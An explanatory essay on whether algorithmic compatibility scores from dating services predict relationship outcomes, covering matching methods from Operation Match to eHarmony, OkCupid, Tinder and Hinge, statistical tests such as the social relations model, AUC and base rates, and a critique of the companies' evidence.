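# Do algorithmic compatibility scores predict relationship outcomes?

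## What is a compatibility score and how is it calculated?

A compatibility score is a number, rank or verdict that an algorithm produces to rate how well two people suit each other. Dating services have issued such scores since the 1960s, first on printed sheets sent by post and now on phone screens. Some services show the score as a percentage or points total next to another user's photograph. Others hide it and use it only to decide whose profile a user sees first. The algorithm is a fixed series of steps for turning information about people into a result, and some of the best-known ones are simple enough to work out by hand.

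A service normally calculates a score before the two people have met, and often before either knows the other exists. *Online Dating*, a review of the psychological evidence by Finkel, Eastwick and colleagues (2012), identifies two assumptions behind this practice: that some pairs will do better than others because the two individuals suit each other from the start, and that questionnaires or similar measurements can detect this in two strangers. Either assumption could be false. If people come to suit each other mainly through what happens after they meet, no questionnaire can detect it beforehand.

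### From class project to AI matchmaker

Finkel and colleagues describe an early attempt at computer matchmaking, a 1959 class project at Stanford University in which students programmed an IBM 650 to pair 49 men with 49 women for a party. The guests answered questions about age, height, weight, religion, personality and hobbies, and the program calculated a difference score for each of the 2,401 possible couples. It matched the couple with the lowest score first, then continued with the people who remained. The differences grew as the pool shrank, and some of the last matches were odd. The project led to one marriage.

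Commercial services followed within a few years. Joan Ball's St. James Computer Dating Service in Britain made its first match in 1964, according to the American broadcaster KEYT. Harvard students launched Operation Match in the United States in 1965. Jeff Tarr, one of the founders, recalls in KSJD's *Operation Match* (2025) that the idea came mainly from their own lack of success at dating. Customers filled in a printed form, Compatibility Research's *Operation Match* (1965), and posted it with $3. In return, they received the names, addresses and telephone numbers of at least five people. The business closed in 1968.

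In 1969 a wealthy university trustee, whose daughter could not find suitable partners, offered $100,000 for a nonprofit computer dating service that would also gather research data. Three leading psychologists of relationships, George Levinger, Elaine Hatfield and Zick Rubin, reviewed the available matching questionnaires for it, then dropped the project. Levinger wrote that the review left them with little confidence that they could devise satisfactory matches, and that they were not ready to promise clients better ones "than they could find on their own".

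The internet revived the business. Match opened in 1995 as a searchable collection of personal advertisements. eHarmony followed in 2000 with matching that it presented as scientific. Its founder, Neil Clark Warren, had spent years working with troubled marriages, and the Association for Psychological Science describes an early questionnaire of more than 400 items. OkCupid let users answer as many questions as they liked and showed them a match percentage. A few companies sold genetic matching. After 2008, smartphone apps shifted the emphasis to people nearby. Users of swipe apps such as Tinder accept or reject one profile at a time, based largely on photographs.

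The newest products bring back the matchmaker who picks for the client. Known, an American app, interviews users by voice. Justin McLeod, the founder of the dating app Hinge, promises that his new product, Overtone, will drop the usual conventions of dating apps, a plan that SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates (Aug '26)* (2026) called vague. In Singapore, FirstDate matches government workers by algorithm, according to SEXTECHGUIDE's *Dating Appdates Oct '26* (2026).

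Most of these products calculate their verdicts in one of four ways, or in some mixture of them.

### Similarity of traits

The simplest method is to compare two people's answers to the same questions and add up the differences. Suppose two people answer three questions on a scale from 1 to 5, one with 1, 4, 2 and the other with 2, 4, 5. The differences are 1, 0 and 3, which add up to 4. A lower total means a closer match. The weakness of this method is that a shared taste for camping counts as much as a shared wish for children, unless the questions are weighted.

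eHarmony's approach was to let data from existing couples decide. Buckwalter, Carter and colleagues, in *Method and system for identifying people*, an early patent that the company holds, describe the procedure in detail. A large number of people, including both members of existing couples, fill in a survey with numerical answers. Many of the answers go together (people who like camping may also like hiking), so a statistical technique, factor analysis, merges correlated answers into a smaller number of factors. Each person also completes the Dyadic Adjustment Scale, a standard questionnaire about satisfaction in a marriage. Regression, which finds the weights that best relate one set of numbers to another, then yields two separate equations.

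The individual equation estimates how satisfied a person will be in relationships generally:

C = w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + …

Each F is the person's value on a factor, and each w is that factor's weight. The service uses C to sort its users into "unlikely", "average" and "good" classes, and it may turn away those in the "unlikely" class.

The couple equation has the same form, but in place of each factor stands the difference between the two partners on that factor:

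CI = w₁ΔF₁ + w₂ΔF₂ + …

For a new user, the service picks candidates from the same class or a similar one, calculates CI for each, and keeps those above a threshold or the few with the highest CI. It can also calculate CI from the candidate's side and add the two results.

Only the couple equation concerns compatibility, because the individual equation gives the same result whoever the partner is. A service could therefore raise the average happiness of its couples just by refusing people who tend to be unhappy with anyone, without knowing who suits whom. Both equations also come from data on people who had already chosen each other, but the service applies them to strangers.

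Eharmony customers now answer 70 questions and see a score between 60 and 140 on every profile. The company describes scores of 110 or more as off the charts, encourages users to get in touch at 100 or above, and treats 60 to 99 as a base level. On its British site, eharmony calls 100 a good average and explains the score in terms of the traits on which two people are alike and those that may cause friction. Neither description includes the formula or links scores to a frequency, such as the share of pairs scoring 120 who go on to meet.

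### Fit between one person's wishes and the other's answers

Similarity is a poor guide when people want someone unlike themselves. The remedy is to ask each question twice, as Operation Match did. Tarr remembers the aim as finding someone with exactly the same interests, but the 1966 form, which survives as Compatibility Research's *Operation Match* (2020), describes the aim as finding a date "who meets your specifications", not necessarily someone similar. Students described themselves in one column and their ideal date in another. They entered a zero in the second column if the answer did not matter, and the computer skipped it. The computer used race, religion, age, height and distance as filters, removing candidates outside the stated limits before comparing anything else. Students set the weights themselves for whole groups of questions, such as interests.

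OkCupid published its formula in *Calculating Match Percentages* (2012). For each question, users give their own answer, mark the answers they would accept from someone else, and rate how much the question matters. Ratings are worth 0 points for irrelevant, 1 for a little important, 10 for somewhat important, 50 for very important and 250 for mandatory. The company's example has two users, "you" and B, with two questions in common.

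| Question | You answer | You want | Points at stake for you | B answers | B wants | Points at stake for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How messy are you? | Very organized | Average or very organized | 50 | Average | Average | 1 |
| Have you ever cheated in a relationship? | No | No | 1 | Yes | No | 10 |

B gives you an acceptable answer on messiness and the wrong one on cheating, and so earns 50 of your 51 points, or 98%. You fail B on messiness and satisfy B on cheating, which earns 10 of 11 points, or 91%. OkCupid multiplies the two percentages and takes the square root, an operation known as the geometric mean:

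√(0.980 × 0.909) = 0.944, or about 94%

Christian Rudder, one of OkCupid's founders, reaches the same 94% in a recorded lesson with a slightly different example. He describes taking the nth root, where n is the number of questions, which matches the square root only because his example has two questions. With 50 questions, the nth root would push nearly every pair's score towards 100%, so the square root in OkCupid's written explanation must be the right version.

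The geometric mean lowers the score of one-sided matches. If two people satisfy each other at 50%, their score is 50%. If one is wholly satisfied and the other not at all, their score is zero, whereas an ordinary average would still give 50%. The two methods give nearly the same result when both people are highly satisfied. A pair at 90% and 100% scores 94.9% with the geometric mean and 95% with an ordinary average.

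OkCupid then subtracts a margin for thin evidence, equal to 1 divided by the number of shared questions. With two shared questions the margin is 50 percentage points, so the 94% is displayed as about 44%. With 50 it is 2 points, and a score of 99% requires at least 100 shared questions. OkCupid calls the result the lowest statistically valid value. That description is generous, because the margin of error in an opinion poll shrinks with the square root of the sample and would be closer to 14 points with 50 answers. OkCupid says it tried several formulas and worried, among other things, that a harsh margin would hide users who had answered few questions.

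The match percentage is calculated from shares of importance points, so 94% does not mean a 94% chance of anything, although OkCupid said it liked to think of the figure as the probability that two people would get along. Even if 98% and 91% were independent probabilities, the chance of both coming true would be their product, 89%, not the square root of that product, 94%. In the example, you match at 94% with someone who has cheated on a partner because you marked that question as only a little important. Marking a question "mandatory" does not exclude people who fail it either. Someone who fails your one mandatory question but satisfies twenty very important ones still earns 1,000 of 1,250 points, or 80%. OkCupid chose not to make "mandatory" a filter because many users apply the label freely.

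### Learning from behaviour

Both questionnaire methods depend on people knowing what they want and reporting it honestly. Swipe apps ask fewer questions and work instead from records of who saw whose profile, who liked it, who passed, and which likes were mutual.

Tinder's early system combined these events into a single hidden number per user, called the Elo score after the chess rating system. A chess player gains more by beating a strong opponent than a weak one. Engadget's *Tinder ditches its hidden desirability scores* (2019) explains that a user's score similarly rose when a more desirable person liked them back. The score measured general popularity, so it could match two people whom others liked about equally, but it didn't measure whether they would like each other. Tinder now calls Elo outdated and lists other factors: activity on the app, distance, interests, likes and "Nopes",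 and whether a photo resembles those the user liked before.

A service can estimate a user's individual taste, rather than relying on popularity, by comparing users. If two women have liked mostly the same men, and one of them also likes a man the other hasn't seen yet, he is a reasonable suggestion for the other woman. Harvard's *Tinder romance algorithm* compares this to Amazon's product recommendations. It gives the example of a user who asks for partners no older than 26 but keeps approving people in their mid-thirties, and who then sees more people of that age.

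Unlike a product on Amazon, a recommended person also has to agree. McLeod told Fortune (2024) that Hinge builds a "taste profile" from the people a user likes and the people who like that user back, and gives the two equal weight. Suppose a model estimates a 50% chance that Ana will like Ben and a 10% chance that Ben will like Ana. If the two are independent, the chance of a mutual like is only 5%, and Ana might do better with someone she is a little less likely to like but who is more likely to like her back.

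Hinge adds a further step for its daily "Most Compatible" suggestion. Logan Ury, then its director of relationship science, said in Punkee's *Hinge Has Revealed How Their 'Most Compatible' Actually Works* that the company combines machine learning with the Gale–Shapley algorithm. In the textbook version, everyone in one group proposes to their first choice in the other group. Those who receive several proposals provisionally keep the best and reject the rest, and those who were turned down propose to their next choice, until the proposals stop. At that point, no two people would both prefer each other to the partners they got. Gale–Shapley doesn't predict anything. It requires a ranked list of preferences from every person, and if a model has guessed those lists wrongly, the matches will be based on the wrong preferences.

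In 2025 Hinge introduced a deep-learning system, which uses a large neural network to find patterns in users' stated preferences, dealbreakers and past behaviour. It shows two people to each other only if each meets the other's dealbreakers, and it ranks the profiles each user sees. Hinge warns that when a user skips a profile too quickly, the system may treat similar people as unsuitable too.

### A language model's judgment

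A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. A dating service can use one to collect information that wouldn't fit in a multiple-choice form. South China Morning Post's *No more swiping?* (2026) describes how Marie Lansley, a San Francisco woman using the service Known, talked with an artificial voice for about 15 minutes about her upbringing, personality, education, past relationships and whether she wanted something serious. Weeks later she received one match, with a written summary of why the two might be compatible. He was not her type, and she was not keen on the $15 charge for meeting him. By October 2026, *AI Dating App* (Song, 2026) described Known's interviews as lasting 30 minutes.

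It is harder to establish how an interview leads to a match than how any of the older methods work. An engineer could build such a system in at least two ways. The model could convert each interview into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the system could then look for people whose lists are close together. This is the similarity method with richer input. Alternatively, the model could be given two people's interviews or profiles and prompted to predict whether they would get on. In that case there is no formula to inspect, and a small change in the wording of the prompt may change the prediction. The written summary is not reliable evidence of how the match was made, because a model can generate plausible reasons for a match that it reached in some other way.

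Hinge's *What is Your Type Lately* describes a feature the company is testing that uses both stated and inferred preferences. Users say in their own words whom they are looking for, such as a "dog lover", and can edit the traits that Hinge has inferred from their likes. They then get five profiles a day. Hinge cautions that the traits it infers about other people may be inaccurate.

### Scores on display and rankings out of sight

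OkCupid's match percentage and eharmony's points are displayed scores, meaning that the user sees a number for a named person and can take it into account. Tinder orders profiles by a hidden ranking. Hinge's "Most Compatible" falls between the two because it tells the user that someone is a good match but doesn't show a number. Known tells the user that someone is a good match and gives reasons.

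A displayed score can change how someone feels about a match or behaves towards it, even if the score is inaccurate. OkCupid once tested this possibility on its own users. A hidden ranking instead affects who meets whom, and users cannot know whom they missed. It also mixes compatibility with other considerations. Tinder gives priority to people who are active at the same time, because a match with someone who never opens the app is useless. The first profile in the queue may therefore be there because its owner is online and lives nearby.

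### What the score is supposed to forecast

A compatibility score might predict any of several outcomes, from a first message to a long marriage, and different services try to predict different ones.

| Outcome | What would count as success | A service that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | The other person returns the like or answers | Tinder: a match, then a conversation straight away |
| Date | The two meet in person | Hinge: "going on great dates" |
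| Attraction | Having met, each likes the other | Compatibility Research: you will like your dates and they will like you |
| Relationship | The two become a couple | eharmony, in its app-store text: a higher score means a greater chance of falling in love |
| Satisfaction | The partners rate their relationship highly | Buckwalter and colleagues: estimated satisfaction with a particular partner |
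| Staying together | The couple lasts for a stated number of years | eHarmony's founding aim, in the account of the Association for Psychological Science: steering people away from bad marriages |

Success at one level may not carry over to the next. An attractive photograph may bring many replies but have no bearing on whether a couple is content ten years later. Companies can also observe some outcomes more easily than others. They can record many likes and replies within hours, which gives a system that learns from behaviour plenty of data. Dates mostly happen out of their view. Hinge lists exchanges of phone numbers among the data it uses for matching, which is about as close as an app can get to observing a date without asking users. Satisfaction and staying together take years to measure, and by then the couple has usually deleted the app.

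Some services have linked a single score to several outcomes. OkCupid advertised that it used "math to get you dates", while Rudder said the match percentage expressed how happy two people would be with each other. In the app store, eharmony describes its score as the chance of falling in love. On its Canadian site, the company says the score indicates how well two members will get along, and that a score of 100 or more "doesn't predict a flawless relationship" but is worth a message and possibly a date.

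## What would show that a score predicts anything?

Testing a score means comparing it with what later happened to the pairs, whichever outcome the service has in mind. A good result can still mislead, because some people like nearly everyone they meet and others appeal to nearly everyone. A model that detects either sort of person will get many predictions right even if it contains no information about which two people suit each other.

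### Separating compatibility from popularity

Psychologists pull these influences apart with the social relations model, which David Kenny and Larry La Voie developed in the late 1970s. As Kenny (2021) explains, it splits one person's view of another into separate components. For liking, they add up like this:

rating = grand mean + actor effect + partner effect + relationship effect

The grand mean is the average of all the ratings. The actor effect is how much a person tends to like potential partners in general, and the partner effect is how much others tend to like that person. The relationship effect, the part that should be called compatibility, is how much one person likes a particular other beyond what the actor and partner effects predict. Kenny defines it in *Mathematics of the SRM* as the interaction of actor and partner, which arises only from the combination.

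Suppose three women at a speed-dating event rate three men from 1 to 9.

| | Dan | Eli | Finn | Average given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 9 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Beth | 6 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Carol | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Average received | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

The grand mean is 5. Alice gives 6 on average, so her actor effect is +1. Dan receives 7 on average, so his partner effect is +2. Alice's expected rating of Dan is therefore 5 + 1 + 2 = 8. She gives him 9, so the relationship effect is +1. Beth's expected rating of Dan, calculated the same way, is 7. She gives him 6, so her relationship effect is −1.

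A model could predict 7 for Dan, 5 for Eli and 3 for Finn, whoever is rating them. It would put the men in the right order for all three women, but it would also make Dan the top match for all three. If each man can go on only one date, the actor and partner effects add up to the same total however the six people pair off. The best arrangement (Alice with Dan, Beth with Finn, Carol with Eli) has a total rating of 18, and the worst (Alice with Eli, Beth with Dan, Carol with Finn) has a total of 12. The whole difference comes from relationship effects, which the model does not predict.

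Real ratings also contain error, since Alice may have been in a good mood when Dan sat down. Joel, Eastwick and Finkel estimated this error in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* using three questions that students answered after each four-minute date. Relationship effects made up 31% to 36% of the differences in desire, partner effects 23% to 26%, and actor effects 12% to 14%, with error making up the rest. So there was plenty of compatibility to predict, at least in the sense of one person especially liking another.

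This method requires each person to meet several others. Kenny warns that it does not work when everyone belongs to only one pair, as most married people do. A couple who are happy after ten years may be unusually well suited, or they may be two people who would have been happy with almost anyone. Joel and colleagues note that telling these explanations apart would require following the same people through several relationships.

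*Social Relations Modeling Information* (Kenny, 1998) also requires the ratings to be graded rather than yes or no. If the women in the example had said yes to anyone they rated 6 or higher, all three would have chosen only Dan, and the data would have shown no relationship effects. Likes and passes on a swipe app have the same limitation.

Popularity can also dominate the rankings in a working system. *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations* (Sekiya, Otani and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Japanese service CoupLink ranks women for a male user. The service multiplies the chance that the two would like each other by the chance that each of them logs in. A woman who uses the app more can therefore rank above one he is more likely to like. Sekiya and colleagues found that this kind of ranking kept recommending a small group of very responsive women, and that likes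 sent to the most sought-after of them seldom led to conversations.

### Variance explained and AUC

Variance explained is the share of the differences in an outcome that a model accounts for. Joel and colleagues use this formula:

variance explained = 1 − (mean squared error ÷ variance of the outcome)

The mean squared error is the average of the squared gaps between prediction and result. Guessing 5 for every rating in the example gives a mean squared error of 4, which is also the variance, so the formula gives zero. The model based on the men's popularity has a mean squared error of 1.33 and therefore explains 67% of the variance, which would be an exceptionally strong result in psychology. But the model explains none of the variance in the relationship effects alone, because it makes the same prediction for every woman.

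The figure can also be negative. If a model's mean squared error were 4.2, the formula would give −5%, and guessing the average every time would be more accurate. Several of the models that Joel and colleagues built for relationship effects fell slightly below zero.

For outcomes that either happen or don't, researchers often report the AUC ("area under the curve"). It is the chance that a model ranks a random case where the outcome happened above a random case where it didn't. For example, a model might give risk scores of 80 and 40 to two couples who later part, and 60, 30 and 10 to three who stay together. There are six ways to pair a couple who part with a couple who stay together. The couple who part have the higher score in five of those pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.0.

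AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so dividing all five by ten would leave it at 0.83, even though the risks would look tiny. AUC also doesn't filter out popularity. If a rating of 6 or more counts as a success, the popularity model ranks Dan's three dates above the other six and gets a perfect AUC of 1.0.

### Testing on new people

All these measures make a model look more accurate than it is if its builders calculate them on the same people they used to build it. In one of their two samples, Joel and colleagues had 182 predictors for only 163 students. With more predictors than people, ordinary regression can usually find weights that reproduce every student's result exactly, even if the answers are random numbers. This problem, called overfitting, occurs when a model fits chance patterns in one group that will not recur in the next.

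An out-of-sample test checks a model on people who were not in the data used to build it. Joel and colleagues ran two such tests using random forests, a method that combined 5,000 decision trees. Each tree sorts cases through a series of splits such as "extraversion above 6". For the first test, the researchers built each tree from a random portion of the data and measured its errors on the rest. For the second, they built models on students who attended events in 2005 and applied them to students from 2007, using 87 measures that both groups had completed. The second test is stricter because the later students had no influence even on which measures went into the model.

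A compatibility score should be tested on new people as well as new pairs. If Dan's date with Alice is used to build the model and his date with Beth to test it, the model can pick up Dan's popularity from the first date and use it to predict the second more accurately.

### Base rates

A base rate is how common an outcome is before any prediction is made. Suppose 100 of 1,000 couples will break up, and a test is right about 90% of those who will and 90% of those who won't.

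| | Will part | Will stay together | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test predicts parting | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Test predicts staying | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The test flags 180 couples, and only half of them break up. Couples who stay together are nine times as common as couples who break up, so a 10% error rate among them produces as many false alarms as correct warnings. The test is still informative, since a flagged couple has a 50% chance of breaking up and an unflagged couple about a 1% chance. But its overall accuracy of 90% is no better than that of predicting that all 1,000 couples will stay together.

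The same check makes a well-known kind of headline somewhat less impressive. The University of Washington's *UW researchers can predict newlywed divorce marital stability with 87 percent accuracy* (2000) was about 95 couples, 16 of whom divorced. A prediction that none would divorce would have been right for 79 couples, or 83%.

Base rates are lower still for strangers who have only just met. *From dating to mating and relating* (Asendorpf, Penke and Back, 2011) followed 382 speed-daters over a year and put the chance of a relationship with a speed-dating partner at 4%. Among 1,000 cases with that base rate, a test that was right for 90% of the cases that led to relationships and 90% of those that didn't would pick out 36 of the 40 relationships and wrongly pick out 96 other cases. About 27% of its positive results would be correct. Such a test could still be useful to a single person, because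 a positive result would mean a nearly sevenfold higher chance of a relationship, but "90% accurate" would not mean that nine in ten recommended partners would work out.

### Information leakage

A service has to calculate its score before two strangers meet, so a fair test can't include anything they learn about each other afterwards. Using predictors that wouldn't exist yet at the time of the forecast is called information leakage. Joel and colleagues once did this deliberately to check their method. The models could predict relationship effects when they included ratings that the students filled in after each date, such as how much chemistry they felt. The method could evidently detect such effects, but a matchmaker couldn't have made the same forecast because those ratings didn't exist before the date.

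Leakage is harder to spot when the predictor looks like a stable trait. Eastwick and Finkel (2008), in *Speed Dating*, cite research in which people who thought well of their relationship tended, within a month or two, to change their description of an ideal partner to fit the partner they had. If couples fill in a questionnaire about their ideals after they have met, the happy ones may appear to match each other's wishes partly because they are happy, so the questionnaire has to be completed before they meet.

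A near-perfect result is a reason to ask when the answers were collected. *Predicting Divorce Prospect Using Ensemble Learning* reports 100% accuracy in predicting divorce from a questionnaire. It also reports about 97% for precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of actual cases that the model finds), although predictions with no errors would score 100% on both. If people answer such questions when their marriage is already over, sorting them correctly doesn't show that the model can predict divorce in advance.

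### Pairs that nobody observes

Dating services mostly learn about the pairs they introduce. Suppose a service introduces only pairs with a score of at least 100, and 20% of them start dating. The pairs it didn't introduce might have started dating at the same rate, and the service couldn't tell from its records. This is a selection problem, which means that the cases available for study differ systematically from the cases the question is about.

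Studies of existing couples have a similar problem. Two people with little in common may become a couple only if something else draws them together, such as strong physical attraction. The dissimilar couples in a survey would then be unusually attracted to each other, which would make similarity look less important than it is among strangers. Similarity could also look more important than it is if happy couples grow more alike over time.

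Speed-dating removes much of the selection in who meets whom. In the University of Münster's *"Date me for Science" speed-dating study*, 400 singles completed questionnaires and then attended one of 42 events, where five women and five men each met everyone of the opposite sex. The researchers could therefore observe pairs that no matchmaker would have chosen. But the follow-ups, at 10, 20 and 40 days and again after a year, included only pairs in which both people had said yes, so the later data were again subject to selection.

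### The comparison group

People who join a dating service may want a relationship more than other singles do, or have more money, and either could help them find a partner without any algorithm. Finkel and colleagues therefore proposed an experiment that would randomly assign people to the real algorithm or to one of three comparison groups.

| Comparison group | How participants find partners | What participants hear about the matching | Explanation that the comparison tests |
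|---|---|---|---|
| Wait list | On their own, joining the service only after the study | Nothing | The service attracts people with better prospects |
| Placebo | Random introductions, within limits such as age, education and sexual orientation | The same scientific claims as the algorithm group | Belief in the match improves the outcome |
| Matchability only | The service uses each person's general prospects and ignores fit | The same scientific claims as the algorithm group | The service does better by excluding people who are hard to match |

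If the algorithm beat only the wait list, that might be because its users met more people. The comparison with the matchability-only group is the crucial test of compatibility, because that group's matching leaves out only the fit between two particular people.

### The ideal study

An experiment on the score itself could be even stricter. Researchers would score single people before any of them met and state in advance which outcome the score should predict. They would then introduce randomly chosen pairs, some high-scoring and some low-scoring. Each participant would have introductions of both kinds, so that a popular person would raise the results for both equally. Neither the participants nor the staff who dealt with them would see the scores, to prevent an expectation effect, in which being told the score changes how people behave or feel. The researchers would collect graded ratings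 after the first meeting and follow every pair for years, including those that didn't start a relationship.

If the researchers compared satisfaction only among the pairs that became couples, they would bring back the selection problem that the random draw had removed. A fairer test would include all introductions and compare how often high-scoring and low-scoring ones led to a couple who were still together and content after, say, five years. The score should also beat a simple alternative, such as a forecast based on popularity, age and distance.

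Such a study would have to be large. If 4% of low-scoring introductions and 6% of high-scoring ones led to relationships, the improvement would be valuable. By the standard formula, a study would need roughly 1,900 introductions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Those 3,800 introductions would produce only about 190 couples to follow. A university would struggle to arrange this, but a large dating service could set aside a small fraction of its recommendations for random pairs and record their scores without showing them to users.

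Finkel and colleagues searched the literature in 2012 and found no randomised experiment on the effectiveness of dating sites or their matching procedures. In 2017 Joel and colleagues knew of no research that had measured people before they met and followed them as they became an established couple. Asendorpf and colleagues had come close to this design by following participants for a year, but the chance of a relationship was only 4%, which left very few couples to analyse.

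Other researchers have carried out parts of the design. Eastwick and Finkel describe a 1970 experiment by Donn Byrne and colleagues that sent students on a short date with either a similar or a dissimilar person, in effect assigning them to high-scoring or low-scoring matches on one simple measure of compatibility. Gerlach (2017) recorded the partner preferences of 763 singles and tracked them for five months, but left them to find their own partners.

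CoupLink has tested a new recommendation method in a field experiment on a live service. According to the AEA RCT Registry's *Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations*, Sekiya and colleagues randomly chose one of two areas of Japan to receive the method for two weeks. Choosing randomly between only two areas can't balance the differences between them, so the researchers compared how results changed over time in each. The new method limited how often the service recommended the same women. Across all women, its effect on the chance of a "date", defined as a mutual like on the app, was too small to distinguish from zero, though it was positive once the researchers excluded the most sought-after 0.1% of cases. The trial did not measure whether the two people ever met.

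## What evidence have matchmaking companies offered?

Dating companies have the scores, the users' details and some of the outcomes, so they could test their algorithms more easily than anyone else. According to Finkel and colleagues, eHarmony was the first modern matching site to claim scientific validity. The best-known studies were conducted by eHarmony's staff or paid for by the company. They compare married couples who met through eHarmony, or online generally, with married couples who met in other ways, so they leave out everyone who joined the service and never married.

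### eHarmony's married couples

In a 2004 press release reproduced by Online Dating Post (2004), eHarmony said a study of 1,347 married couples had found that the couples it matched were more satisfied than similar couples who had been married for the same length of time. Three researchers at the University of Arkansas later examined the scientific claims of several dating sites. The university's *First Time Ever I Saw Your Profile* reports that, in one eHarmony comparison, they found the matched couples had been married for six months on average and the other couples for two years. If this was the 2004 study, the press release was wrong about the length of the marriages, which matters because couples tend to give glowing answers in their first months of marriage.

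Carter and Buckwalter, two of the inventors named on eHarmony's patent, published a fuller study five years later. *Enhancing Mate Selection through the Internet* (2009) compared couples whom eHarmony had introduced with couples from a commercial survey panel who had met without a matching service. Both authors worked for eHarmony and disclosed a financial interest in its success.

| | Matched by eHarmony | Comparison couples |
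|---|---|---|
| Couples | 1,062 | 1,040 |
| Average age at marriage | 38.5 | 26.5 |
| Average years married | 2.4 | 14.4 |
| Bachelor's degree or higher | 68% | 32% |
| Household income of $60,000 or more | 75% | 43% |
| Called their marriage "extremely happy" or "perfect" | 66% | 39% |
| Had ever regretted marrying their partner | 18% | 37% |
| Couple's total on the Dyadic Adjustment Scale | 238.5 | 216.7 |

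The difference in satisfaction is large, with about 60% of the matched couples scoring as high as the top quarter of the comparison couples. Because the two groups also differed in most other ways, Carter and Buckwalter repeated the analysis with 157 couples from each group, all married for five years or less and at the age of 24 or later. They adjusted the results for income, education, age and number of children. The gap hardly changed, with matched couples scoring 238.4 and comparison couples 220.4.

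These adjustments do not solve the main problem, which is how the couples entered the study. The matched couples had told eHarmony about their engagement or marriage, and the company encouraged such announcements with contests and holiday prize draws. Couples already having doubts would have been less likely to write in. About half of the participants had also answered earlier eHarmony surveys. Carter and Buckwalter concede that some couples may have wanted the company to see them as a "success", and call for future research with more random samples.

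eHarmony's admission policy may have widened the gap further. Finkel and colleagues cite press reports that the service rejected applicants who had married too many times or whose answers suggested depression. The comparison couples had passed no such test, and screening alone can raise the average happiness of a service's couples.

The study also reports that the matched couples were more alike, and that more similar couples were more satisfied. The correlation between similarity and satisfaction was 0.63, which would mean that similarity accounted for about 40% of the variance in satisfaction. But the couples answered the 124 questions used to measure similarity after they had married, and these included how happy, fulfilled and depressed they felt. Two people in a good marriage tend to answer such questions similarly because the marriage is good, so the similarity score partly reflects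 the satisfaction it is supposed to predict.

eHarmony's system had assessed each of its couples before they were introduced. Carter and Buckwalter do not report whether the couples it rated most compatible turned out happier than those it rated only just good enough. That would have been a more direct test of the algorithm than any comparison with outsiders.

### Counting weddings

eHarmony's most widely advertised figure was the number of people who married because of it. socalTECH (2010) reports the company's claim of 542 a day in the United States, which came from a survey that the polling company Harris Interactive conducted among 7,994 people who had married between January 2008 and June 2009. eHarmony credited itself with 148,311 marriages in that period, or 4.77% of the national total. The figure of 542 counts both spouses, so it corresponds to 271 weddings a day.

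A count of weddings depends heavily on how many people use a service. Another matching company, weAttract, used the sites' own statistics to estimate that a user had a 1 in 500 chance of marrying any given person eHarmony recommended. At that rate, a user would need to date 346 matches to have an even chance of marrying one of them, which would take 19 years at about 1.5 matches a month. The estimate came from a competitor, and it doesn't show that eHarmony's algorithm was bad, because neither company gave the marriage rate for random introductions. If that rate were only 1 in 5,000, 1 in 500 could be an excellent result.

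In 2011, Finkel and colleagues collected other claims from dating sites, and the Arkansas researchers looked at one by Match. These claims concern very different outcomes.

| Claim | Outcome | Missing information |
|---|---|---|
| PlentyOfFish: 145 million visitors a month | None; the figure describes the pool of users | What happened to the visitors |
| SpeedDate: up to 15 live video meetings in under an hour | A first conversation | Whether the people liked each other |
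| JDate: hundreds of members meet their soul mates each week | A relationship of some kind | How JDate knows, and out of how many members |
| eHarmony: 542 people marry each day | Marriage | The number of users, and how many would have married anyway |
| Match: twice as many marriages as any other site | Marriage | The number of users, and how many later divorced |

Swipe apps can count matches and exchanged phone numbers, but neither figure reaches as far as attraction in person.

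### What the 2012 review asked for

The psychologists Finkel, Eastwick, Karney, Reis and Sprecher set two minimum conditions for accepting a site's scientific claims. The site must describe its methods in enough detail for other researchers to repeat the work, and it must rule out other explanations for its results, such as the kind of people it attracts or their faith in the algorithm. The psychologists concluded that no site had met either condition. They found no peer-reviewed paper, or even a web page, that explained a site's matching criteria in enough detail for replication. Other researchers had been asking for fully documented studies since at least 2004.

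Some companies claimed far more than eHarmony did. ScientificMatch, which compared customers' immune-system genes, promised a better chance of a satisfying sex life, less cheating by women and healthier children. Finkel and colleagues considered genetic matching premature at best, because studies had produced mixed results on whether real couples choose each other based on these genes. ScientificMatch apparently closed while they were finishing their review. The co-founder of GenePartner, another genetic matching service, called its system "really, really accurate" on the American television programme *Good Morning America*.

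The review found no compelling evidence for the algorithms, though an algorithm could work without having been properly tested. Two of the review's five authors went further in *The Scientific Flaws of Online Dating Sites*, published in Scientific American. They wrote that the available evidence suggested matching algorithms were "negligibly better" than random pairing within limits such as age and education. They inferred this from research on other couples, since no experiment had compared an algorithm with random pairing.

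### Could matching work in principle?

That inference rests on the review's most ambitious argument, that even the best possible algorithm of this kind would probably predict very little. Finkel and colleagues divide the influences on a relationship into what each partner is like, how the two treat each other, and what happens to them. A questionnaire can cover personality, values and personal history, but not how two people who have never spoken will argue or comfort each other, or future events such as a factory closure or a child's illness. The sites also neglected some risks they could have asked about, such as unstable employment or a history of substance abuse.

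The information a matchmaker does have predicts relationship outcomes only weakly. Neuroticism, a tendency to experience negative emotions, is the personality trait with the largest effects on relationships. But it generally accounted for less than 5% of the variance in satisfaction in an analysis of several long-term studies cited in the review. Parental divorce roughly doubles a person's risk of relationship difficulties, but most of the variance remains unexplained. Both factors describe one person, regardless of the partner. They could help a service screen out poor prospects, which is useful according to the review, but they don't identify who suits whom. Similarity of personality, the usual basis for matching people, added only about 0.5% to the variance explained in the large surveys that are the most rigorous, according to the review.

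One weakness of the argument is that its three headings overlap. How two people argue depends partly on what they are like, so a good questionnaire might capture some of it in advance. The review allows for this and claims only that traits do not fully determine behaviour and events. Experiments would be needed to find out how much a questionnaire could capture.

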